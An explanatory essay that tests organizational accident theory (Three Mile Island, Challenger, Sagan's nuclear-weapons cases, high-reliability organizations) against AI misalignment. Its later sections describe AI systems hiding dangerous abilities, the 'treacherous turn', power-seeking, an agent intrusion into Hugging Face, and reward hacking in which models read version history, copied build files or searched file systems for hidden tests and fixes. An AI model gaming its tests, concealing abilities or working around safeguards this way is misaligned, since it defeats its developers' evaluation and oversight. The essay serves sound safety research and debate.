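# Why misaligned AI may not fit the organizational accident model

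## How organizational accident theory explains disasters

Organizational accident theory is a family of explanations for disasters in nuclear plants, spacecraft, chemical works and other hazardous technology. Its founders, mostly sociologists and psychologists writing between the 1970s and the 1990s, looked beyond operator error to the way ordinary parts interact and the habits of the organizations that run the technology. Engineers, regulators and accident investigators use their vocabulary today, and AI safety researchers have borrowed it.

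Some AI researchers think organizational accident theory is a poor fit for misalignment, in which a trained AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. They argue that a misaligned system differs from a faulty reactor because its fault arises in training and is hard to see inside the model, and because the system may search for ways around its safeguards (the barriers, monitors, rules and reviews meant to stop or catch harmful behaviour). Others reply that the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 look like ordinary organizational failures. Accident theorists made different claims, so judging between these views requires some care about what each theorist claimed.

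### Complexity and coupling

The field's best-known idea comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the American sociologist Charles Perrow placed technological systems on two scales. Interactive complexity is how much a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Coupling is how readily trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene.

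*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his own theory, lists the features of complex and linear systems and of tight and loose coupling. In a complex system, parts are close together, subsystems share connections, feedback loops run between them, operators rely on indirect information about the state of the process, and people's understanding of the process is limited. A linear system has separate subsystems, dedicated connections and direct information. In a tightly coupled system, people can't delay or reorder steps, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those designers built in beforehand. Loose coupling lets people wait, reorder the work or find a substitute on the spot.

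The two scales vary independently, as some of Perrow's examples show.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities |

A dam is linear because a failing wall is easy to understand, but it is tightly coupled because operators cannot isolate the failure once it starts. A university has many unexpected interactions, and people there even value them, but it is loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision the next term. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not combine in unexpected ways with a breakdown near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread along a path unrelated to the order of production. A system's position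 on the chart can also change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when controllers gained separation rules and narrow routes that kept aircraft apart.

Perrow used the two scales to distinguish two kinds of accident. In a component-failure accident, something breaks and the consequences follow in an understandable way. In a system accident, which he also called a normal accident, two or more failures, possibly small, interact in a way that designers, written procedures and training did not anticipate. The interaction defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and tight coupling spreads the damage. By "normal" he meant inherent in the system, not frequent. He thought system accidents were rare and component-failure accidents vastly more common.

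By Perrow's own count, system accidents, the idea for which he is famous, make up only a small share of disasters. He did not include the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas release at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion or the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He blamed such preventable accidents on pressure to produce, on investigators with an interest in faulting the operators, and on firms' ability to pass the cost of risk to the public. Explaining these disasters requires the work of other organizational accident theorists.

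Perrow argued that if a system combines complexity, tight coupling and the potential to kill hundreds of people, trying harder will not make it safe enough. He thought society should abandon such a system, shrink it, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He doubted that extra safety devices would help, since each one adds parts that can interact.

### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of one accident, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Unit 2 was a pressurized-water reactor. Pumps drove water through its hot core under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. That water heated a separate loop of water in the steam generators, and steam from the second loop drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which normally held a cushion of steam above its water, kept the pressure in the reactor's own loop steady.

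The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Two years later, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow wrote that the trouble probably started with a faulty check valve, which had let water into the equipment that purified the turbine's water supply. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have.

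A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. A backup water supply should have carried that heat away, but workers had closed two valves on the backup line for a routine test and had not reopened them. The steam generators in this maker's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in rival designs, which is an example of tight coupling.

Pressure rose in the reactor's loop, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to lower it. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Staff had added that indicator after an earlier failure of the same valve, but it showed only whether a signal had been sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Cooling water escaped as steam through the valve while the operators believed it was closed.

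The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was high and rising because steam forming elsewhere in the loop was pushing water up into it. Emergency pumps had begun to force in fresh water, but the operators cut the flow back. They had been trained to fear a completely full pressurizer, a condition they called "going solid" that could damage the plant. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, they turned those off as well. The water fell below the top of the core and the fuel overheated. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credited the insight of a newcomer, who arrived about two hours into the accident, with saving the rest. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people nearby received an average extra dose of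 about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray.

Perrow counted four failures: the loss of the main water supply, the closed backup valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. Three of these kinds of failure had happened at the plant before, and operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together they produced correct readings that pointed to the wrong conclusion, which is what Perrow meant by complexity. The plant was also tightly coupled because the steam generators could boil dry in a short time.

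People disagreed about what caused the accident. Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, held that one valve had failed and that the operators had then ignored correct procedure. The President's Commission on the accident spread the blame widely but twice named the operators' actions as the major cause. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the NRC, faulted the equipment design, the way information was presented, the procedures and the training. Perrow sided with the operators. Some of the industry's own experts had also feared a full pressurizer, and cutting back the flow counted as an "error" only once people knew what kind of accident it had been.

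Perrow's own article shows that at least two engineers had foreseen the interaction he treated as unimaginable more than a year before the accident. On September 24, 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the staff found the fault before it harmed the core. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and proposed warning every plant with similar equipment. His memo moved slowly up through the company to the customer-service division, which gave no clear answer. Separately, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described the dynamics of such an accident in a report that the NRC had by November 1977.

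Perrow answered that signals look like warnings only in hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them, and the customer-service division had other urgent work, much of it required by new safety standards. This explains well why people missed the warning, but it does not prove that nobody could have acted on it in the months available. Many readers have therefore seen Three Mile Island as a failure to learn as much as a product of complexity.

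### Disasters that build up slowly

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters as slow failures of learning. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he examined the public inquiries into three disasters and found recurring features: rigid institutional beliefs, decoy problems that drew attention away from the real one, and neglect of complaints from outsiders. He also divided the history of a disaster into stages. As the retrospective article *Barry Turner* describes them, an organization begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions to match. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict those beliefs build up unnoticed until a trigger brings them into view.

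In 1966, a heap of coal waste slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales and killed 144 people, most of them children. There had been reports of similar slides elsewhere, and people outside the coal industry had anticipated the danger, but nobody responsible for the site was thinking about it. Two years later, at the Hixon level crossing in England, the operators of a huge road transporter worried so much about electrical arcing from the overhead line that they never considered whether a slow vehicle would clear the track before a train came.

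Most safety engineers now picture accidents using a model from the British psychologist James Reason. An organization protects itself with layers of defence, such as alarms, procedures, physical barriers and supervision. Every layer has holes in it, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through all the layers. Reason distinguished active failures, the slips of people at the controls, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that lie unnoticed until other events turn them into an accident. The closed backup valves at Three Mile Island were a latent condition because they did no harm while the main pumps ran.

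Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe the holes as moving and changing shape, so that they will eventually align however many slices there are. They also report a sensible objection from the accident researcher Shrivastava and his colleagues, that the inevitability of an alignment has no practical importance if the expected wait for it is far longer than the system's working life. The same objection applies to Perrow, because "bound to happen" is a weak guide to policy without a rate. In 1981 Perrow did give a rate, expecting about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants within five years, but the forecast is hard to score because it includes near accidents. The NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power.

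In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people who see a warning so often carry on. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as routine because nothing bad has followed yet. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals in those joints had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers at NASA and its contractor analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and cleared the next flight, until they came to expect damage that the design had never allowed for.

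Vaughan looked for misconduct and found that people had mostly followed the rules. Her account is therefore hard to reconcile with Perrow's description of Challenger as a case of large mistakes, though both thought NASA could have prevented the accident. If Vaughan is right about the history, no single decision would have seemed like a large mistake to a competent engineer, and an inspector in 1985 would have found the damaged seals fully documented, with a signed justification.

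### Organizations that rarely fail

A rival group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organizations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations, and studied the people who operate nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes their work as partly a reaction to Perrow.

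In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five habits. Staff in these organizations are preoccupied with failure. They report every mistake, study near misses, and treat a long run without trouble as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. The organizations resist simple interpretations by hiring people from varied backgrounds and holding frequent adversarial reviews. A small group always keeps a detailed picture of current operations and checks whether known inputs explain what the system is doing. Teams practise improvising so they can respond to surprises without consulting a manual. Finally, the hierarchy is deliberately loose, so anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly travels across the whole organization instead of up a fixed reporting line.

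Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central command, because there is no time to consult, while complex systems need local discretion, because only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of failures. He thought no organization could easily be both centralized and decentralized. The high-reliability school answered that its organizations centralize goals and culture but decentralize decisions. Long training gives everyone the same priorities, so a junior operator can act alone without working against the others. According to an account that Dietterich cites, the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard.

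The weakness of the high-reliability school's evidence is that its researchers chose organizations with good records. A good record may reflect good practice or luck, and the two can look the same from outside. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to tell them apart by studying the American nuclear weapons force, which had never suffered an accidental detonation or started an accidental war. The force had money, discipline, layers of redundancy and the strongest possible reason to be careful, so if the high-reliability school was right anywhere, it should have been right there. Sagan worked out what the archives should show if each school were right, then checked them, paying particular attention to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the force was on high alert.

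One of the incidents he recovered began around midnight on October 25. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the security fence for an intruder. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the klaxon that ordered interceptor aircraft to take off. The pilots ran to F-106 jets carrying nuclear weapons. They knew there would be no practice drills during the alert, so they concluded that war had begun. The aircraft were already moving when an officer checked with Duluth and learned of the mistake, and someone drove a car towards the runway, flashing its lights to stop them.

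Nearly everything in this story was a precaution. The guard did his job, the linked alarms were there to warn other bases of saboteurs, and the ban on drills was meant to prevent confusion. A wiring fault that would have been harmless if no alarm had been raised combined with these precautions and nearly launched nuclear-armed aircraft for no reason. Perrow's theory fits the incident well, and Reason would have called the faulty wiring a latent condition. A defender of the high-reliability school could fairly point out that one person's phone call and another's quick decision to drive onto the airfield kept the planes on the ground.

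Sagan weighed many such episodes and judged that, on the whole, they supported Perrow. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow credits Sagan with strengthening the theory on two points. The first is that people in an organization can know and work out only so much when problems, solutions and staff are all coming and going at once. The second is that groups within an organization pursue their own interests. Units within the nuclear force protected their own standing, training suffered, and officers often learned nothing from an accident or learned the wrong thing. Safety was one of several goals and regularly lost out to the others. Sagan later extended the argument, claiming that backup systems can themselves make matters worse.

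Others think both schools begin their explanations too late in a system's history. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, uses the example of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in the last days of the Gulf War. The cause was a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists already knew of the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that soldiers would leave the system running for so long. The article argues that neither complexity nor the Army's culture explains such a failure, which it attributes to the distance between the software's builders and its users. It cites research on military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the earliest stage of design.

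Attempts to reconcile the two schools usually consider how organizations change over time. In the version Williams and Yampolskiy summarize, a well-run organization starts out as the high-reliability school describes it. Then its members find quicker ways of working, and practice slowly diverges from the written rules. The organizational researcher Scott Snook called this practical drift, after studying how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Drift does little damage while work is routine. When an emergency suddenly requires close coordination, people discover that they have been following different rules, and the kind of accident Perrow described becomes possible. The engineer Nancy Leveson set both schools aside and proposed a theory that treats safety as a control problem.

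### Trained systems and three disputed assumptions

People design the parts of reactors, shuttles and missile batteries to a specification, whereas a modern AI model gets its behaviour through training. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as text into an output. Engineers write the training program, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line. The numbers start out more or less random. The program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. In later stages, people or other programs score the model's answers and actions, and further small shifts make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called a reward, and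 the method is called reinforcement learning. Developers choose the data and the rewards, and they can watch what the finished model does. But nobody chooses what any particular number should stand for, and working out how the numbers produce a given behaviour is a hard research problem.

Critics who doubt that accident theory applies to misaligned AI say the theory rests on three assumptions. One is that people understand the parts of a system and are surprised only by how they combine. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox could have fully explained a relief valve, a pump or a steam generator. Nobody can yet explain a large trained model that fully, even though the model may be a single part of a larger product.

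They say the theory also assumes that someone could have found the defect by looking. An inspector could have found the closed valves at Three Mile Island or the crossed wires at Volk Field in an afternoon, and engineers had already written reports on the damaged seals and the Patriot's clock. But an inspector might miss a model's unintended aim even when looking in the right place.

The remaining assumption is that nothing inside the system is trying to get past the defences. The holes in Reason's slices line up by chance. No one at Duluth or Volk Field was looking for a flaw in the alarm circuit. An AI model that pursued an unintended goal with some skill might look for holes in the defences.

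The critics may have oversimplified the theorists' views. Perrow listed limited understanding among the features that make a system complex, Turner wrote about hazards that whole institutions failed to see, and Sagan found archival records of officers deliberately working around safety rules. Later sections examine whether the theories make any of the three assumptions, or whether the assumptions only describe the accidents the theorists studied.

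## The argument that misaligned AI is a different kind of failure

When AI researchers took up accident theory, most treated AI as one more component in a hazardous system. They asked what would happen if operators could not follow what the component was doing, or if it acted too fast for anyone to step in. Researchers discussed whether an AI system might pursue a goal that nobody intended in a separate literature, and the two literatures came together only gradually.

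### What the borrowers took

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI applications may be even more susceptible to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He thought AI scored high on both of Perrow's scales. Learned models are opaque, so operators can neither anticipate everything a model will do nor easily reconstruct why it did something. In financial markets, cyberspace or combat, AI systems are also very tightly coupled because they act faster than a human supervisor can follow. He exempted some uses, such as algorithms that courts consult before sentencing, because courts move slowly enough for officials to notice a bad score.

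Maas shared Perrow's distrust of safety devices, noting that people who trust an automatic monitor or cut-off may take more risks. Following Sagan, he also noted that safety competes with other goals. A team close to a release deadline may not want to report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident to itself for fear of revealing how its model works. High-reliability organizations study near misses closely, but Maas pointed out that for some AI applications nobody knows what a near miss would look like, so an organization may get few warnings before a serious failure.

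Maas did not discuss misalignment. One safety device he mentioned was the behavioural tripwire, an alarm that shuts a system down if it does something forbidden, for which he cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom was writing about machines that might work out how to avoid such an alarm, but Maas considered only whether it might malfunction.

The computer scientist Dietterich drew on the high-reliability school and wanted engineers to build its five habits into teams of people and machines. For example, an AI system should check its own behaviour for anomalies and combine several different models so that a critical error in one does less damage. He also thought nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events, catching 234 people with outstanding warrants but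 getting 2,451 false alarms. A police force could cope by having staff check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera confronting someone who might be armed could not.

Dietterich does not discuss misalignment in his note either, and one of his proposals would trouble anyone worried about it. He suggested that AI systems should monitor their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations when they detect them. This makes sense if the AI is a dependable member of the team, but if nobody can check what the AI is pursuing, the proposal gives authority over the team to the member that people understand least.

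Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, applied Perrow's theory to AI that could cause human extinction. They focused on "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world in ways people could not stop or reverse. They wrote that if AI turned the whole world into a complex, tightly coupled system, the theory would predict catastrophic failures by default. They also cited the high-reliability school's contrasting finding that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident. They left open whether people could ever manage prepotent AI that well indefinitely, and asked why anyone would take the risk.

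Some of what Critch and Krueger wrote about misalignment has no counterpart in Perrow or the high-reliability school. They listed several ways a dangerous AI system might get out against its developers' wishes. A development team might release it through a haphazard mistake, which Critch and Krueger compared to a nuclear meltdown. Or a running copy of the system might acquire its own deployment as a goal and find a way to achieve it without permission. Investigators could trace both events to the same weak security measure, but in the second case the system would have been looking for the weakness.

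Williams and Yampolskiy turned accident theory into a checklist. For each thing an AI system controls, an assessor scores the coupling, the complexity, the energy involved, and the gap between how widely people use the technology and how well they understand it. The assessor also records how quickly the AI's output takes effect, and whether a person would notice a fault and could correct it.

Williams and Yampolskiy then added a separate evaluation, because some AI poses "unique dangers that traditional risk analysis does not cover". They grade a system from 0 to 3 on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape the environment meant to contain it, and how easily people could mistake it for a human. Any grade of 2 or more calls for standard cybersecurity measures, as if the AI were a weak human adversary, and a grade of 3 calls for isolating the system from outside networks.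 The evaluation was a precaution against a danger with few recorded examples. Of 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures, they counted eight that involved malicious intent, and only two in which the AI itself could be considered malicious. In one, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players. In the other, Wikipedia bots made competing edits on behalf of their human creators.

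Other writers who used Perrow's theory also left misalignment out. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged AI to be complex but still loosely coupled, because few products passed one model's output to another, whereas Maas had thought many applications were already tightly coupled. They expected coupling to tighten, and they proposed adding two properties to Perrow's scales. The first is how easy a technology is to obtain. AI is much easier to obtain than a reactor, so a failure could begin almost anywhere. The second is how much error people accept, since developers release AI systems that work only up to a certain level of accuracy, which nobody would accept from a nuclear plant. They assumed no fatal risks "any time soon", partly because AI systems could not yet take on tasks outside their design. That reasoning dated quickly,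 since companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### The argument in steps

The case against relying on accident theory is spread across several works, most of them about the dangers of AI in general and not about Perrow or Sagan. Its steps fit together like this:

1. The fault originates in training. Developers can follow every procedure and install no defective part, and still produce a model with an aim that nobody wanted.
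2. The fault is hard to see. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its parameters, and good behaviour in a test is compatible with more than one aim.
3. The model may work against its safeguards. If it is capable enough and the safeguards stand in its way, it may look for gaps in them, or behave well until nobody can stop it.
4. Methods for preventing accidents assume that people can find faults by looking, and that faults do not search for a way past the defences.

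Therefore, methods for preventing accidents are not sufficient for misaligned AI.

The conclusion allows that accident methods may be useful, and even necessary. But it depends on a claim about those methods as well as on claims about AI, so someone could accept everything the critics say about training, opacity and safeguards and still reply that people who run hazardous technology have long dealt with hidden faults and determined opponents, such as the saboteurs the guard at Duluth was there to watch for.

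The worry about training is the oldest. Critch and Krueger trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act too quickly for people to interrupt. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell before he realized he should have stopped production.

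Wiener assumed that a person had written the purpose down. Training adds another gap, because the score that shapes a model only stands in for what the developers want. Williams and Yampolskiy write that the designer wants a useful agent, while the agent's goal is to maximize reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim about training, arguing that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them.

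Some faults that originate in training are ordinary. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers at OpenAI were training a system to write helpful, uplifting responses when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while cleaning up their code. Training then encouraged what it should have discouraged, and the system produced hate-filled and sexually explicit text overnight without anyone stopping it. Perrow or Reason could easily have explained this combination of a small slip and a lack of supervision.

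A fault is not a new kind of failure just because it originates in training. The critics need cases in which a model acquired an unwanted aim even though nobody made a mistake in training it. Even then, a defender of accident theory could point to Vaughan, who explained the Challenger disaster without finding much rule-breaking.

The critics' claim about opacity is open to dispute, because Maas used the same fact to argue that AI does fit the accident model. Perrow counted limited understanding as one mark of a complex system, so a trained model would be an extreme case of what he described.

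The critics' best answer is that a reactor is hard to understand mostly because of how its parts combine. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that reactors rest on well-established theory and that engineers test their components under extreme stress. AI has no comparable theory, and developers often cannot explain why a design choice works, even in hindsight.

This difference is real, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not conclude that accident theory fails. They recommended that organizations worry less about eliminating every accident and more about stopping accidents from becoming catastrophes, which is close to Perrow's advice to loosen coupling.

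### A system that works against its safeguards

The argument rests mainly on the claim that the system may work against its safeguards. In misaligned optimization, a system actively searches for ways to reach an unintended end, including ways around obstacles. The best-known version of this idea is the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and stops cooperating once it is strong enough to succeed. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour may be poor evidence of safety. Sagan and the high-reliability school disagreed over whether a good record reflected luck or good practice. In Bostrom's scenario, it could also reflect the system's own strategy.

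In his 2016 talk *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, Yudkowsky compared making AI safe with cryptography, where designers must assume an intelligent opponent. He also argued that an AI system working as intended should not be searching for ways to defeat its safeguards at all, even if its developers expect the search to fail, so a system that does this has already gone wrong before any safeguard fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that power is useful for almost any aim, so a capable system with the wrong aim may have a reason to seek power and resist correction. He listed both poor understanding of AI systems and the possibility that they could be adversarial among the reasons AI may be unusually hard to make safe.

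Critch and Krueger described two ways a system might come to conceal a dangerous ability. A system that can plan and reason about people might learn to "work around" measures that prevent its deployment. Alternatively, a selection process might favour systems that happen to hide what they can do. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, tests each for a dangerous ability, and discards every version that displays it. If two versions have the ability but do not show it in the test, the developer keeps both. The developer's tests have therefore selected for concealment, although neither version planned it.

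The selection route makes it harder to separate accidents from adversaries. Critch and Krueger noted that people can worry about this kind of concealment without attributing intention to the system. An organizational theorist could describe the case of the twenty models as a badly designed inspection regime, like one that teaches contractors which defects inspectors look for, while a security specialist could describe it as a defence that trains its own attackers. The organizational description fits the planning route much less well, because the system would be responding to the particular safeguards it faces.

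Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book compares the problem of controlling a superhuman AI with three existing kinds of engineering. Engineers can't repair a space probe by hand once they have launched it. A nuclear reactor, Perrow's favourite example, can run away faster than its operators can react, with little margin for error. In computer security, attackers look for unusual inputs that the designers never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI combines these difficulties, and that its developers understand their product far less well than reactor engineers understand theirs. They could therefore accept most of what Perrow says about reactors and still think it covers only part of the problem.

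Hendrycks and colleagues' classification of AI risks also suggests two kinds of failure. They divide catastrophic risks into malicious use, competitive races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They describe organizational risks as accidental, illustrate them with Chernobyl, Challenger and Three Mile Island, and recommend a stronger safety culture, audits, several layers of defence and better information security. They describe the danger of rogue AIs as internal. It includes systems that pursue flawed objectives to an extreme, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive people into thinking they are under control. They consider these problems more technical than the others and recommend research into how to keep AI controllable.

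This is evidence that researchers who know Perrow's work still want a separate category for misalignment. It is weaker evidence that any particular disaster would fall into only one category, because the categories sort causes and a disaster can have several. A company might ignore its staff's warnings, deploy a deceptive model and lose control of it. The organizational failure and the misalignment would both help explain the disaster, and preventing either might have prevented it.

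### Misalignment as an engineering problem

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity or the internet, and argue that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

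Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the critics that misalignment differs from an accident. In a misalignment case, they write, "the system works as designed or commanded", but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. They disagree with the critics about how to defend against it. They put the main defences, such as stronger cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, in the systems that a model might damage rather than in the model itself, and expect them to protect against both misuse and misalignment.

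They also borrow from safety engineering the fail-safe, which returns a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and the circuit breaker, which halts operations when a measurement crosses a threshold. They take from computer security the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. Most of these measures do not require anyone to know a model's goals. If they work, opacity matters much less than the critics think.

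Their account of testing rests on how organizations adopt technology. They consider a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. This is a good answer to the fear of a powerful but obtuse machine, but it does not answer Bostrom, whose AI would understand what its testers wanted and behave that way during the tests.

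Narayanan and Kapoor recognize the gap and address deception separately. They accept that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers can examine the inside of a model, which few defenders can do with a human opponent, and can use AI to help detect deception. If a model's deception still goes unnoticed, there are further defences outside the model. They add that the value of looking inside depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Their answer therefore relies partly on future progress in overcoming the opacity that the critics cite.

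One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how hard testing can be even without deception. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of the signals it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but a useful prediction has to come before that. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other high-stakes institutions adopt complex AI slowly. But the fault also got through testing when nothing was trying to hide it, and the hospitals were protected because they discovered it afterwards, when the harm was still bearable.

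"AI as Normal Technology" classifies catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research might settle the question. It compares misalignment with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and more measurements resolved the doubt. Nuclear war is different, according to the paper, because further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. The asteroid comparison supports research more clearly than it supports delay, because the asteroid did not react to being observed, while critics mainly fear an AI system that might.

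Much of the disagreement depends on how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI's help, which they say makes control far more tractable. Anyone who accepts their forecast has good reason to treat misalignment as one more engineering hazard, managed mostly by safeguards outside the model. But if AI does become more capable than they expect, those safeguards will have to hold against a system that is better than their designers at finding gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the question in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

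## Failures that training produces

The critics' argument begins with training, which they say can give a model an unwanted tendency even when every program involved runs correctly.

### How training strengthens the wrong thing

In coding tasks, training can reward behavior that developers don't want. To teach a model to repair bugs, developers build a practice setting called an environment. It contains a copy of a real software project with a known bug, plus automatic tests that a correct repair would pass. The model works on the bug, the tests run, and training makes whatever led to a pass more likely. Because the reward depends only on the tests, if the model passes by copying an answer, training strengthens copying as readily as it would have strengthened repair. After many thousands of rounds, the model applies what it has learned to tasks it wasn't trained on.

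*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes a simple case of reward hacking. The task was to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, but the version history in the project folder still included the fix. The model displayed the fix with a standard command, changed the function and checked the result. In another environment, it copied finished code from a folder of build files.

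Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. The model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still played skilfully, but it had learned to reach the end of the level, and nothing in training had distinguished that from collecting the coin.

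CoinRun is the better example for the critics because no answer had leaked and no test was faulty. But a defender of accident theory could say that the designers should have varied the coin's position, and that a good reviewer might have told them so.

### Leaks that engineers can find

Many of the flaws that allow reward hacking are mundane. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another training project, lists 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One public set of coding tasks returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another exposed the official repair through the project's history, as in the Django case, and a third left reference solutions inside the model's workspace. The team had audited its environments before training, but wrote that "the real test came during training", when increasingly capable models were trying to maximize reward.

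*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. The developers added training examples based on those cases, which they say improved the model's alignment. They then used a separate AI agent to search their environments for weaknesses, and it found many that their cleanup procedures had missed. They repeatedly fixed the weaknesses and reran the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit.

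These failures fit Reason's model. A version history left in a folder is a latent condition, like the closed valves at Three Mile Island, and the engineers found it by looking. The repair lists suggest that a good deal of reward hacking still starts with such bugs, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that in today's models it is no longer "a mere collection of localized implementation bugs".

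The survey's claim about what happens after someone fixes the bug has better support. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected the version-control system's data files, and then searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some went much further than others. Gui regards the behaviour as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers, not as a sign of intelligence. He tested finished models and did not train them, so his account of where they learned it is an inference, though the leaks other teams have described make it plausible.

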